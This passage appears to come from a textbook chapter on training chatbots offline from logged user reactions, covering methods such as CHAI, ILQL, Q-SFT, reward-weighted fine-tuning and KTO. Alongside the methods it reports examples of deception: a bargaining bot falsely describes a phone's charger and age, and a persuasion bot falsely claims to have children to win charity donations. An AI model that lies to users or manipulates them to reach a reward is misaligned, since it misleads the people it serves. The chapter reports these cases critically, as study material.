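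Verma and colleagues tested three versions against five automated buyers, with 200 negotiations for each pairing. The best version closed a deal in 88.7% of negotiations and earned 67% of the list price on average, counting failed deals as zero. The same language model without Q-values closed 32.9% and earned 21%. Most of the improvement came from closing more deals, since the average price of a completed sale rose only from about 64% to 76% of the list price. An older system with hand-designed dialogue moves earned about as much as the best version (66%).

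Sixteen people also bargained twice each with the plain proposal version of CHAI and rated it 15.8 out of 20 for fluency, coherence, relevance and human-likeness, compared with 12.8 for the language model alone. These ratings support the claim that CHAI talks more sensibly, but the evidence that it gets better prices comes from the automated buyers.

Verma and colleagues also acknowledge that nothing in the reward makes CHAI truthful. In a sample conversation, a buyer asks whether an iPhone comes with a charger and how old it is. CHAI replies that it comes with a charger and has been used for just a month, although the advertisement mentions neither.

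### Implicit language Q-learning

Implicit language Q-learning, or ILQL, the method of Snell and colleagues, avoids proposals altogether. It treats each token as an action and trains a transformer with two kinds of output, or *heads*: one gives a Q-value for every token in the vocabulary, and the other gives the state value of the text so far. The state value takes the place of the maximum in the Bellman update:

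$$L_Q = \mathbb{E}_{(s,a,r,s')\sim D}\big[(r + \gamma V(s') - Q(s,a))^2\big].$$

If $V(s')$ were the average value of the logged continuations, this would reproduce the logging policy's values. ILQL instead trains $V$ by *expectile regression*, which penalises errors unequally:

$$L_V = \mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim D}\big[\,|\tau - \mathbf{1}(u<0)|\,u^2\,\big], \qquad u = \hat Q(s,a) - V(s).$$

Here $\hat Q$ is the lower output of two slowly updated Q-heads. The squared error has weight $\tau$ when a logged action is worth more than $V$ and $1-\tau$ when it is worth less. At $\tau = 0.5$, $V$ is the ordinary average of the logged actions' values. As $\tau$ approaches 1, $V$ approaches the value of the best action in the log, without the program having to score any action that isn't in the log.

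In the bug-report example, treating each reply as a single action, one logged reply after the question is worth 1 and nine are worth 0. The loss is lowest where the upward and downward pulls balance:

$$\tau \cdot 0.1\,(1 - V) = (1-\tau)\cdot 0.9\,V \quad\Longrightarrow\quad V = \frac{0.1\,\tau}{0.1\,\tau + 0.9\,(1-\tau)}.$$

| Expectile parameter $\tau$ | Value of asking for the version | Preferred first reply |
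|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.10 | "Reinstall" |
| 0.7 | 0.21 | "Reinstall" |
| 0.8 | 0.31 | "Reinstall" |
| 0.9 | 0.50 | The question |
| 0.99 | 0.92 | The question |

The preference switches to the better path at about 0.86. Snell and colleagues tried 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9 on most tasks and 0.6 on another, and only 0.9 would be high enough to produce that switch here.

The value of "reinstall" stays at 0.4 whatever the setting, because $L_Q$ uses ordinary squared errors and so averages over users' reactions, which the chatbot can't choose. The expectile gives more weight to the best of the chatbot's own options.

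ILQL also has a *conservatism* term, which lowers the Q-values of tokens that are missing from the log:

$$L_{\mathrm{cons}} = -\alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim D}\left[\log \frac{e^{Q(s,a)}}{\sum_{a'} e^{Q(s,a')}}\right].$$

This is the standard loss for predicting the next token, applied to Q-values instead of the model's usual scores. Its sum runs over tokens, so computing it exactly takes little compute. One version of CHAI has a similar term, but it sums over whole replies and has to be estimated from samples. When Snell and colleagues reimplemented CHAI, generating those samples took more than 30 hours of preprocessing.

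To write a reply, ILQL leaves the language model's weights alone and adjusts its token probabilities:

$$\pi(a \mid s) \propto \pi_0(a \mid s)\, e^{\lambda\,(Q(s,a) - V(s))}.$$

Here $\pi_0$ is a model that imitates the log, and $Q - V$ is the *advantage*, the amount by which a token's Q-value exceeds the state's value. Since $V(s)$ is the same for every token, it cancels when the probabilities are rescaled to sum to 1. Suppose $\pi_0$ asks the question 10% of the time and otherwise says "reinstall", and the Q-values are 0.5 for asking and 0.4 for "reinstall". The chatbot then asks the question 14% of the time with $\lambda = 4$ and 73% of the time with $\lambda = 32$. A company can change $\lambda$ without retraining, but a high $\lambda$ makes the text repetitive.

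### When the best reply was only lucky

In the example so far, we have assumed that the fix really is worth 1. In a real log, the only evidence for that value might be a single thumbs-up.

Suppose the chatbot tried ten different fixes after asking for the version, once each, and each fix would please only 10% of users. There is a 65% chance that at least one of them got a thumbs-up. If exactly one did, the log looks like the original example, with one reply worth 1 and nine worth 0. ILQL with $\tau = 0.9$ then values the question at 0.5 and ranks it above "reinstall", so the company gives up a reply that pleases 40% of users for a path that pleases 10%. Raising $\tau$ to 0.99 increases the overestimate, while the plain average gives the correct value of 0.1.

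The safeguards do little here. Conservatism mainly penalises tokens that the log lacks, and the lucky fix is in the log. Taking the lower of two Q-heads doesn't help much either, because both heads learned from the same rating. Repetition does help. If the log contained a hundred rated trials of the same fix, minimising $L_Q$ would average their outcomes, and luck would have little effect on the estimate. A network also pools evidence from similar replies, so a lucky fix among many failed ones may get a value well below 1. But users rate so few messages that the log will rarely contain many ratings of the same fix. If one reply in a thousand gets a reaction, as with hearts for Meta's chatbot, a company would need about 100,000 uses of a fix to collect a hundred reactions.

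### ILQL's results

Snell and colleagues first built a log to favour their method, using the word game Wordle, in which a player has six attempts to guess a five-letter word. Expert games made up 9% of the log. Another 45.5% came from a player who opened like the expert and then wasted turns by repeating the first two guesses, and the rest came from a mediocre player. As with the version question, the best opening usually led to a bad result. ILQL gave the best moves higher values more often than its averaging version ($\tau = 0.5$) did. Its advantage was small on games that people had posted on Twitter, where ILQL averaged 2.13 wrong guesses and the averaging version 2.23.

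The dialogue task was a game in which the model asked questions about a hidden picture. It lost a point for each turn until a program could pick out the picture well enough from the conversation. The log came from an existing collection of dialogues about pictures, but a simulator answered the questions in the tests. In two variants, the model lost two more points whenever its question drew a "yes" or "no", or any uninformative answer. Scores closer to zero are better.

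| Method | Standard reward | Penalty for yes/no answers | Penalty for any uninformative answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation of the whole log | −5.25 | −10.85 | −15.16 |
| Imitation of the best conversations | −5.07 | −7.48 | −9.13 |
| Averaging version ($\tau = 0.5$) | −5.14 | −5.91 | −7.63 |
| ILQL | −5.21 | −5.57 | −6.57 |

With the standard reward, ILQL had no advantage, because the people in the log already asked good questions. When the reward changed and the logged questions were no longer good examples to follow, Q-values helped a great deal, but the averaging version already achieved most of that gain. With the yes/no penalty, averaging improved on imitation by 4.94 points, and the higher expectile added only 0.34. Snell and colleagues reported the best of 12 settings for ILQL but the best of only three for the averaging version, which slightly favors ILQL.

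CHAI, adapted to this game, matched ILQL's score of −5.57 but took more than twice as long to produce a dialogue. The $\Psi$-learning method of Jaques and colleagues scored −10.05, barely better than imitation, and often produced incomprehensible text.

The other task, writing comments on Reddit, is closer to learning from users' reactions. The model writes only one reply, and the difficulty is that the ratings are noisy. The log held 4 million comments. One reward came from an automatic toxicity filter and another from whether readers had given a comment a positive score. Both ILQL and the averaging version learned to write comments that the filter never flagged, whereas a model that imitated only non-toxic comments still produced some toxic ones. Snell and colleagues explain that imitation copies borderline comments that happened to pass the filter, while a Q-value averages over many similar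 comments and so is lower for all of them. Averaging doesn't help with the lucky thumbs-up, because there are too few similar replies to average.

ILQL scored 9.83 out of 10 on readers' votes, and the averaging version scored 6.23. A model that predicts votes assigned these scores, because people couldn't reliably judge which comments Reddit users would like. The toxicity filter also rated the vote-trained ILQL model's comments. They averaged −5.00 with no measurable spread, which means the filter rated essentially every comment moderately toxic. Imitation of the whole log averaged −3.51. Training on votes, which didn't measure toxicity, had therefore made the comments more toxic by the filter's ratings.

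Forty-one people did a small check of the Reddit results. They agreed with the filter about toxicity, and in 282 of 289 comparisons they found the comments written with $\lambda = 4$ more varied than those written with $\lambda = 32$. They read comments but didn't talk with the model, so none of ILQL's results in this study come from conversations with people.

### Token probabilities that carry values

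ILQL's value heads start from random weights, so they have to learn from scratch what each token is worth, even though the language model has already learned a lot about which token is likely to come next. Hong, Dragan and Levine (2024), in *Q-SFT*, suspected that this wastes much of what the model has learned, and that regression towards constantly changing targets becomes unstable in large networks. They therefore trained the model's token probabilities to represent the values.

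Ordinary fine-tuning raises the probability of every logged token. Q-SFT raises it in proportion to a weight $w$ and spreads the rest of the weight evenly over the other tokens:

$$L = -\mathbb{E}_{D}\Big[w \log p(a \mid s) + \frac{1-w}{|\mathcal{A}|-1}\sum_{a' \neq a}\log p(a' \mid s)\Big], \qquad w = r + \gamma \max_{a'} \frac{\bar p(a' \mid s')}{\pi_0(a' \mid s')}.$$

The vocabulary size is $|\mathcal{A}|$, and $\bar p$ is a slowly updated copy of $p$. Total rewards must lie between 0 and 1 so that $w$ can serve as a weight. With a large vocabulary, the loss is lowest when $p(a \mid s)$ is roughly $w\,\pi_0(a \mid s)$, the action's value times its frequency in the log. Dividing $p(a \mid s)$ by the frequency recovers the value, which is why the ratio appears in $w$.

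In the bug-report example, again treating each reply as one action, the fix has a frequency of 0.1 and a value of 1, so $p$ is about 0.1. The ratio is 0.1/0.1, so the question gets a weight of 1. The generic advice gets a $p$ near 0. As with the Bellman update, the question gets the value of the best continuation.

The final policy, however, uses $p$ without dividing it by the frequency:

$$\pi(a \mid s) \propto \pi_0(a \mid s)\, e^{\lambda\, p(a \mid s)}.$$

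If the old chatbot asked the question only 10% of the time, the question's $p$ is about 0.1, while "reinstall" has a $p$ of 0.9 × 0.4, or 0.36. The adjustment then favours "reinstall", even though training correctly gave the question a weight of 1. The question gets the higher $p$ only if the chatbot asked it more than about 29% of the time. Hong, Dragan and Levine prove that, for actions whose value isn't negligible, $p$ lies between the true value and the true value times the action's frequency in the log. As they point out, this caution guards against overestimation, but it can also hide a good reply that the chatbot seldom tried.

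They tested Q-SFT in games and other simulated environments, mostly with a 345-million-parameter version of GPT-2. In Twenty Questions it needed about 13.1 questions on average, compared with 14.2 for ILQL and 17.3 for imitation. In Wordle it matched ILQL. In a simulated web shop it scored 0.63 out of 1, compared with 0.55 for imitation and 0.60 for a prompted GPT-3.5, a much larger model. When they trained larger versions of GPT-2 on a tenth of the Twenty Questions data, Q-SFT clearly outperformed ILQL, which supports their suspicion about wasted knowledge. But even the largest version had only about five times as many parameters as the 345-million one, and none of the tests involved people.

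### Whether dialogue needs many-step values

These methods assume that looking beyond the user's next reaction is worthwhile, and that Bellman updates are a good way to do it. The evidence is stronger for the first assumption than for the second.

In *LMRL Gym*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2023) compared the main methods on eight tasks. For the three dialogue tasks, they collected conversations from GPT-3.5, trained smaller models to imitate each side and used those models to generate the logs. The same kind of model played the conversation partner in the tests. The scores below are scaled so that 0 is the worst possible result, 50 is the average result in the log and 100 is the best possible result.

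| Task | Imitation | Imitation of the best | Monte Carlo values | ILQL | GPT-4 with a prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twenty Questions | 57.1 | 77.1 | 87.1 | 82.9 | 95.7 |
| Guessing a person's city | 30.0 | 48.0 | 88.0 | 75.0 | 92.3 |
| Selling a car | 44.5 | 54.8 | 57.2 | 46.3 | 53.5 |
| Maze, position known | 58.2 | 68.9 | 75.0 | 99.9 | 78.2 |
| Text navigation, position known | 53.7 | 65.1 | 71.9 | 91.8 | 67.5 |
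| Wordle | 79.9 | 79.1 | 94.9 | 97.7 | 15.4 |

ILQL won in the mazes, text navigation and Wordle, but plain Monte Carlo values beat it in all three dialogue tasks. Abdulhai and colleagues suggest that Bellman updates are harder to scale to complex language. Another likely reason is that maze games keep returning to the same squares, which gives ILQL many chances to stitch a good start to a good finish. Two conversations are rarely in the same state after a few messages, so stitching them depends on which states the network treats as similar.

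Monte Carlo values beat both kinds of imitation in every dialogue task, so predicting how a conversation will end was useful. In the car sale, though, they beat imitating the best conversations by only 2.4 points. GPT-4 did best in the two guessing games without any training on the log, but Abdulhai and colleagues think this is because the simulators' data came from GPT-3.5, a related model.

Gupta, Chow and colleagues (2023) tested looking ahead more directly in *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Mixture-of-Expert Dialogue Management*. They built ten versions of a language model, called experts. One is general, and each of the others has a particular tone or aim, such as empathy, cheerfulness, rage or asking questions. At every turn, each expert proposes five replies, and a Q-network chooses among the 50. The reward is the sentiment of the user's next message. The Q-networks learned from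 film dialogue and casual Reddit conversations, and the language model DialoGPT played the user for five turns.

One comparison system set $\gamma$ to 0, so only the next message counted. It scored 4.30 on the Reddit data and 1.30 on the film data, while a version of implicit Q-learning scored 4.25 and 1.47. These differences are within the margins of error, and Gupta and colleagues concede that the standard offline methods may not have been planning at all. Only methods designed around the experts did better, scoring between 4.46 and 4.65 on Reddit and between 2.61 and 3.62 on films. One of them chooses among ten experts instead of among possible replies, which makes the maximum in the Bellman update trivial to compute.

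A reward for sentiment arrives with every message, so a system that looks only one message ahead doesn't miss much. The value of the version question, however, comes entirely later. The study is evidence against estimating many-step values when the reward is the sentiment of the next message, but it provides little evidence about tasks that succeed or fail at the end. Eighty people also gave about 600 ratings of six of the systems. The best expert-based method scored 0.76 for improving sentiment and implicit Q-learning scored 0.72, with standard deviations of nearly 0.5. The system that looked only one message ahead was not among the six, so we can't tell from the ratings whether people notice planning.

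### Adding better replies to the log

None of these methods can recommend a fix that the old chatbot never sent. In *Interactive Dialogue Agents via Reinforcement Learning on Hindsight Regenerations*, Hong, Lin and colleagues (2024) tried to fill such gaps. They gave GPT-3.5 finished conversations, because it is easier to see what somebody should have said after reading how the other person responded, and asked for three places where the speaker could have done better, with a replacement for each. A second model, trained on the log, continued the conversation from one of the replacements, and a language model estimated the reward for the new ending. This made the log five times as large. They then ran ILQL on the enlarged log.

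The invented endings are guesses about how people would have reacted. Hong, Lin and colleagues found that off-the-shelf models made the simulated person too agreeable, so they trained the second model on real conversations. They also trained a version on the least successful quarter of the log to simulate people who are hard to convince.

The starting data were 1,017 conversations in which one person tried to persuade another to donate up to \$2 to a children's charity, and 1,053 in which one person comforted another. For each task, 15 people then talked with the trained chatbots. Donors kept whatever they didn't donate. The table shows averages and standard deviations for the charity task. In the simulated version, GPT-3.5 played the donors.

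| Chatbot | Donation by people | Donation by simulated donors |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation of the best original conversations | \$0.31 ± 0.45 | \$0.42 ± 0.15 |
| Imitation of the best conversations in the enlarged log | \$0.35 ± 0.52 | \$0.51 ± 0.24 |
| GPT-3.5 with a strategy prompt | \$0.51 ± 0.40 | \$0.40 ± 0.22 |
| ILQL on conversations invented from scratch | \$0.52 ± 0.62 | \$0.64 ± 0.21 |
| ILQL on the enlarged log | \$0.57 ± 0.75 | \$0.85 ± 0.27 |

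With real people, ILQL on the enlarged log beat the next-best chatbot by five cents, far less than the spread in donations. Its lead was clear only in simulation. Hong, Lin and colleagues attribute the difference to the larger share of unfriendly and sceptical donors in the simulation, and the method may well be better with such people. But GPT-3.5 both simulated the donors and wrote the improved replies, so the chatbot may partly have learned what works on GPT-3.5.

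The counselling results are somewhat better. Participants rated their negative emotion on a five-point scale before and after the conversation. Their ratings fell by 1.7 points with the new chatbot, compared with 1.4 for a chatbot trained by imitation on the same enlarged log and 1.2 for prompted GPT-3.5. They also found the new chatbot's suggestions more helpful (4.2 out of 5, against 3.4 for both others). However, participants picked their problems from a list in the original data, so the chatbots were not tested on people who had come for help.

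In one of the charity conversations, the trained chatbot tells a parent, "I have children of my own and it pains me to see them suffer." Like CHAI's claim about the phone charger, this is false but helps the chatbot reach its goal. Rewarding a model for how a conversation ends can train it to change what the user thinks or feels along the way. A later chapter examines this problem.

### Why these methods are rare on chat logs

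Nobody in these studies trained on the log of a deployed chatbot with its users' own reactions.

| Study | Conversations used for training | Reward | Tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verma and colleagues | Paid people playing buyer and seller | Sale price | Automated buyers; 16 people |
| Snell and colleagues | Dialogues about pictures; Reddit comments | Identifying the picture; toxicity or votes | Simulated partner; automatic scoring and 41 readers |
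| Abdulhai and colleagues | Generated by models and game programs | Success at the task | Simulators |
| Gupta and colleagues | Films and Reddit | Sentiment of the next message | Simulated user; ratings by 80 people |
| Hong, Dragan and Levine | Mostly generated by models and programs | Success at the task | Simulators |
| Hong, Lin and colleagues | People persuading or comforting each other, plus generated variants | Donation; change in emotion | 15 people for each task; simulated donors |

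Companies publish little about what they do with their logs, so some may use Q-values without saying so. But the research suggests several reasons why they might not. One is that chat logs mostly record scattered reactions and users leaving without comment, rather than a definite result such as a sale price or a correct guess. A value network would carry any mistake about what leaving means back into its estimates for all the earlier replies.

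Long replies are another obstacle because ILQL discounts by 0.99 per token, so a thumbs-up 200 tokens later counts for only 13% of its value. This did little harm with the short questions in the picture game, but a chatbot's reply can easily run to several hundred tokens. ILQL also needs three transformers during training and two to generate text, which is a heavy computational burden for a company with very large models and many users.

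The methods also have a reputation for instability. *Grounded in Reality* (2025), which trains a model from offline logs to take the initiative in conversations, rejects Q-values for this reason, citing the errors that Q-networks make about questions that aren't in the logs. It uses supervised learning, with targets based on what happened later in each logged conversation. This argument applies less to ILQL, which was designed to avoid scoring unlogged actions. However, ILQL has done worse than Monte Carlo values in dialogue, which suggests that this design doesn't solve all of the method's problems.

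Researchers continue to work on value functions, mainly for *agents*, which are language models that carry out tasks over many steps. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Augmented Step-Level Transitions for LLM Agents* (2026) keeps ILQL's expectile regression but assigns one value to each utterance, which shortens the chain of updates. In Snell and colleagues' picture game, however, token values scored better than utterance values (−5.57 against −5.89). These methods suit agents better than chatbots because a program can often check whether an agent's task succeeded and run the agent again.

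A company can get some of the benefit of looking ahead in conversations with less compute by using the reward-weighted imitation in *Offline RL by Reward-Weighted Fine-Tuning for Conversation Optimization*, which needs no value network.

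## Copying or reweighting the well-rated replies

Suppose ten customers of a bank ask its chatbot how to freeze a lost card. The chatbot gives two of them the steps for the bank's app, and both press thumbs-up. It gives three a link to a general help page, and all three press thumbs-down. It gives the other five a phone number, and they press nothing. The bank can train a new policy from this log without estimating Q-values. It fine-tunes the model to imitate the logged replies, with weights that depend on the ratings.

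### Imitating only the liked replies

*Filtered imitation* throws away every reply without a good rating and fine-tunes on the rest:

$$\max_\pi \sum_{i \,\in\, \text{liked}} \log \pi(a_i \mid s_i).$$

This method needs only the text and the ratings, not the old chatbot's probabilities, and one reply per question is enough. In the bank example, the new chatbot always gives the steps.

This method treats a thumbs-down the same as a missing rating, because it leaves both replies out of training. Sodhi, Wu and colleagues (2023) point out in *On the Effectiveness of Offline RL for Dialogue Response Generation* that training makes good replies more probable but doesn't necessarily make bad ones less probable. With only three possible replies this hardly matters, since the probabilities must sum to 1. But a real model might still link to the help page when a customer words the question differently.

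### Weighting replies by their reward

Filtering treats a barely acceptable reply and an excellent one alike. *Reward-weighted fine-tuning* keeps every reply and multiplies its term by its reward:

$$\max_\pi \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n r_i \log \pi(a_i \mid s_i).$$

The rewards must not be negative. Suppose the bank scores a thumbs-up as 1, a thumbs-down as 0 and silence as 0.5. The policy that maximises this sum makes each reply's probability proportional to its frequency in the log times its reward. The steps get 0.2 × 1 and the phone number gets 0.5 × 0.5, so the new chatbot gives the steps 44% of the time and the phone number 56%. The phone number is more likely despite having half the reward, because the old chatbot gave it 2.5 times as often.

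This looks like a poor way to maximise reward. Mukherjee and colleagues justify it by showing that the weighted sum is a lower bound on the expected reward, up to a constant. Their proof starts from the importance-weighted average and uses the fact that $u \ge 1 + \log u$ for every positive number $u$:

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}\Big[\frac{\pi(a \mid s)}{\pi_0(a \mid s)}\, r(s,a)\Big] \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}\Big[r(s,a)\Big(1 + \log \frac{\pi(a \mid s)}{\pi_0(a \mid s)}\Big)\Big] = \mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}\big[r(s,a) \log \pi(a \mid s)\big] + C.$$

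The constant $C$ depends on the old chatbot's probabilities but not the new one's, so training can ignore it and the propensities aren't needed. The logarithm also shrinks extreme weights, so an importance weight of 17,000 counts as only about 10.7. Because $u = 1 + \log u$ when $u = 1$, the bound equals the true expected reward for the old chatbot. Any policy that raises the bound above that level must therefore have a higher expected reward than the old chatbot, provided the rewards are right and there are enough logged conversations.

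The cost appears when the new policy moves far from the old one.

| Policy | Steps / help page / phone number | Expected reward | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old chatbot | 20% / 30% / 50% | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| Reward-weighted | 44% / 0% / 56% | 0.72 | 0.64 |
| Steps only | 100% / 0% / 0% | 1.00 | −∞ |

Always giving the steps is the best policy, but the bound for it is negative infinity because it never gives the phone number, a logged reply with a positive reward. *Proximal Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) describes a variant that tightens the bound by multiplying each term by the ratio of new to old probability, clipped between 0.2 and 1.8. This brings back some of the importance weighting that the bound was meant to avoid.

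Adding a constant to every reward also changes the result. If the bank adds 1, the ranking of policies by expected reward stays the same, but the weighted policy becomes 28% steps, 21% help page and 52% phone number, which is close to the old chatbot. Mukherjee and colleagues deal with this by *standardising* the rewards, which means subtracting the average reward for the same task and dividing by the standard deviation. They generated three conversations per task to do this, but a user log usually holds one. Standardised rewards can also be negative, and then the sum is no longer a lower bound.

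They tested both versions on six sets of questions, each with and without written reasoning, using an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. A scripted simulated user posed the problem, urged the model to think harder, then asked for a final answer. The reward was GPT-4o's score for the conversation. The standardised version had the best accuracy in seven of the 12 experiments and was in the top two in ten. On ARC, a set of science questions, it answered 80% correctly with written reasoning, against 70% for fine-tuning on the best conversations and 38% for the untrained model. Without written reasoning, it answered 78% correctly, against 80% for fine-tuning on the best conversations.

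Mukherjee and colleagues credit their gains to optimising the reward directly, but the reward didn't always rise. On database questions with written reasoning, accuracy rose from 20% to 65% while GPT-4o's score fell from 5.65 to 4.87 out of 10. The accuracy results are good evidence that the method trains a useful model, but weaker evidence that optimising the reward directly caused the gains.

### Comparing each reply with what was expected

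*Advantage weighting* replaces the reward with the advantage, which is a reply's reward minus the average reward for its prompt. In the bank's log the average reward is 0.45, so the steps have an advantage of 0.55, the phone number 0.05 and the help page −0.45. If training drops the help page because its advantage is negative and weights the other replies by their advantages, the new chatbot gives the steps 81% of the time and the phone number 19%.

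Baheti, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Leftover Lunch*, built their method, A-LoL, on this idea. Each training step moves the model in the direction

$$\big(r(s,a) - V(s)\big)\;\mathrm{clip}\Big(\frac{\pi(a \mid s)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a \mid s)},\, 1-\epsilon,\, 1+\epsilon\Big)\,\nabla \log \pi(a \mid s),$$

where $\nabla$ marks the change in the model's parameters that raises the reply's probability fastest. They treat the whole reply as one action, so $V(s)$ is just the reward that the reference model would earn on that prompt. To estimate it, they had the reference model write new replies and scored them automatically. A company therefore needs a reward function that can score replies no user has seen, which thumbs alone don't provide.

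On a public helpfulness and harmlessness dataset of 143,000 conversations, A-LoL discarded about a third of the replies that people had marked as good. Its replies averaged 57.3 on an independent reward model, compared with 51.9 for plain imitation of the good replies and 55.1 for reward weighting. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), a popular method that learns from pairs of replies to the same prompt, scored 58.6 with replies about 60% longer. Human judges slightly favoured A-LoL's variants, though different variants led on safety and helpfulness, and each safety figure is based on fewer than 50 comparisons.

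Baheti and colleagues also trained models on Reddit comments that readers had voted down. The best of these models scored 3.18 out of 5, close to the 3.28 scored by the best model trained on upvoted comments. Both the scores and the training rewards came from automatic measures of fluency, safety and similar qualities. So disliked text can contain good replies, if a company has a way to find them other than readers' votes, but the experiment doesn't show that the votes would have found them.

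Discarding the replies with negative advantages wastes information, but keeping them is risky. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (Le Roux, Bellemare and colleagues, 2025) explains why. If a thumbs-down has a weight of −1, the reply adds $-\log \pi(a \mid s)$ to the training objective, and this term grows without limit as the reply becomes rarer. Going from 1% to 0.01% increases it as much as going from 0.01% to 0.0001%, so training keeps lowering the probability and the model eventually produces garbage. The paper's remedy multiplies the gradient from a bad reply by $\pi/\pi_0$, capped at 1, where $\pi_0$ is the reply's probability under the old model. The gradient then fades as the reply becomes rare. This worked well on mathematics problems with checkable answers, but it requires the old model's probabilities.

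### Telling the model which feedback to aim for

The bank could instead attach the feedback $c_i$ to each prompt, as a label such as "liked", "disliked" or "unrated", and train on the whole log:

$$\max_\pi \sum_{i=1}^n \log \pi(a_i \mid s_i, c_i).$$

When the chatbot goes live, the bank adds "liked" to every prompt. With enough data, the model then follows

$$\pi(a \mid s, \text{liked}) \;\propto\; \pi_0(a \mid s)\, P(\text{liked} \mid s, a),$$

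so in the example it always gives the steps. Filtered imitation leads to the same policy, and so does reward weighting if a thumbs-up scores 1 and everything else 0. Any advantage of *feedback-conditioned training* must come from limited data, where the disliked and unrated replies can help the model learn what separates them from the liked ones.

*Language Models Can Learn from Verbal Feedback Without Scalar Rewards* (Luo, Liu and colleagues, 2025) used written comments in place of labels. GPT-5-nano wrote the comments, so no users took part. On five mathematics tests, offline training raised accuracy from 27.0% to 28.8%, while filtered imitation reached 30.4%. The model learned to follow the comments. On one test, it scored 68.5% when the prompt contained praise and 17.1% when it contained harsh criticism. Filtered imitation had the advantage of using correctness labels, which chat logs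 seldom contain.

### Learning from single good and bad labels

KTO, short for Kahneman–Tversky Optimization, fits thumbs data most directly. Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, based it on prospect theory, in which people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point. Let $\rho = \log\big(\pi(a \mid s)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a \mid s)\big)$, which measures how much more probable the reply has become. KTO maximises the average of

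$$v = \begin{cases} \lambda_D\, \sigma\big(\beta(\rho - z_0)\big) & \text{if the reply is good,} \\ \lambda_U\, \sigma\big(\beta(z_0 - \rho)\big) & \text{if the reply is bad.} \end{cases}$$

The reference point $z_0$ estimates how far the whole policy has moved from the reference model. If training raises the probability of a good reply by changing the model indiscriminately, $z_0$ rises too and cancels the gain. The curve $\sigma$ flattens at both ends, so the push against a bad reply weakens once that reply is rare. This avoids the runaway that Le Roux and colleagues describe. The same flattening makes KTO ignore examples that are very hard to fit, which helps when they are mislabelled but is harmful if they are difficult and correctly labelled.

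KTO needs only a reference model and one reply per prompt, labelled good or bad. Ethayarajh and colleagues tested this by keeping a single reply for each prompt in a set of comparisons, which removed 72% of the data. GPT-4 preferred the resulting model's replies over the fine-tuning targets 63% of the time, against 60% for DPO trained on the pairs. The margins of error were almost four points, so KTO seems to have kept up with DPO on far less data. In a separate test, training with a tag that marked replies as good or bad did worse than DPO in models of 13 billion parameters or more. All the labels came from comparison datasets, and Ethayarajh and colleagues acknowledge that such methods still need tests in real deployments.

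### Whether an unrated reply is a bad one

Filtered imitation gives the same policy whether the bank labels the five unrated replies bad or leaves them out, since it doesn't train on them in either case. KTO gives different policies because it also trains on replies labelled bad. Ethayarajh and colleagues advise setting $\lambda_D$ and $\lambda_U$ so that the good examples together count between 1 and 1.5 times as much as the bad ones. The table below shows the results of a single training step from the old chatbot's probabilities, with a ratio of 1 and the same step size in both cases.

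| Treatment of silence | Steps | Help page | Phone number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Left out | 30% | 20% | 50% |
| Labelled bad | 56% | 19% | 24% |

Labelling silence as bad halves how often the chatbot gives out the phone number. If the silent customers rang the number and froze their cards, the reply worked and the label is wrong. If they gave up, the reply failed, and the chatbot will keep using it if their conversations are left out of the training data.

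With only these three labels, training for long enough would lead to "steps only" either way. In a larger log, the difference can be permanent. Suppose the chatbot gives the phone number 500 times and gets five thumbs-ups and no thumbs-downs. If training leaves out the 495 silent customers, every remaining label is good and the reply becomes more likely. If it counts them as bad, 99% of the labels are bad and the reply becomes less likely.

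The second choice leads to extreme weights when feedback is sparse. With one heart per thousand messages, as at Meta, the weighting rule would give each hearted reply at least 999 times the weight of an unrated one, so a few accidental taps could have a large effect. The most uneven ratio Ethayarajh and colleagues tested was one good example to ten bad. Luo and colleagues suggest a neutral marker for missing feedback, which would let a feedback-conditioned model learn from unrated replies without treating them as good or bad. They have not tried it, and it wouldn't show why people gave no feedback.

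### When imitation is enough

Sodhi and colleagues used three collections of customer-service dialogues to compare filtering, conditioning on the reward, and ILQL, the Q-value method from the previous chapter. A reply earned a reward of 1 if its meaning was close enough to the human agent's reply and 0 otherwise. The table shows the average reward for a small model, with 82 million parameters, trained on 80% of the data.

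| Training method | Retail support | Travel and booking | Film tickets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original imitation model | 0.276 | 0.130 | 0.446 |
| Further training on all its own replies | 0.285 | 0.163 | 0.450 |
| Filtered imitation | 0.307 | 0.179 | 0.453 |
| Conditioning on the reward | 0.321 | 0.171 | 0.460 |

With 20% of the data, conditioning beat filtering on all three, which fits the idea that discarded replies matter most when data are scarce. But with that little data, both scored below the original model on film tickets (0.436 and 0.431). People rated 100 examples on a three-point scale for similarity to the agent's reply. Conditioning scored 2.36, filtering 2.27 and the original model 1.98. ILQL was better at choosing among the original model's replies than at writing its own. When used to choose replies, it clearly led on retail support (0.285, against 0.266 for filtering) and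 about tied with conditioning on film tickets.

These methods were also easier to train. PPO, a standard online method, scored 0.274 on retail support, slightly below the model it started from, and its reward fluctuated during training. Each pass took 1.95 hours, compared with 0.48 for filtering. The imitation methods are stable because they train on existing text with fixed targets. For the same reason, they stay close to replies that have logged reactions and seldom produce the kinds of replies where a reward model's errors do the most harm.

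The argument against these methods is that imitation can't stitch together good parts of different conversations, as Bellman updates can, so it needs examples that went well from beginning to end. These become rarer as conversations get longer. If each turn independently has a 50% chance of going well, one five-turn conversation in 32 goes well throughout, and about one ten-turn conversation in a thousand. Sodhi and colleagues suspect that dialogue offers few chances for stitching, but they scored single replies, so their experiments couldn't have shown a benefit from looking ahead. Abdulhai and colleagues did find a benefit in simulated dialogues, though it was small in the car sale.

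Filtering or KTO should be enough for the bank's card question, because the first reply resolves it and the log already contains a good one. If a fault takes six exchanges to diagnose, a company has reason to want a method that does more than copy or reweight logged replies.

### Results on real users' logs

The papers of 2025 on reward weighting and on conditioning used simulated conversations or simulated feedback. KTO has had a trial on what real users wrote. (A later chapter covers its repeated use on simulated users, and another covers preference pairs made from users' corrections.)

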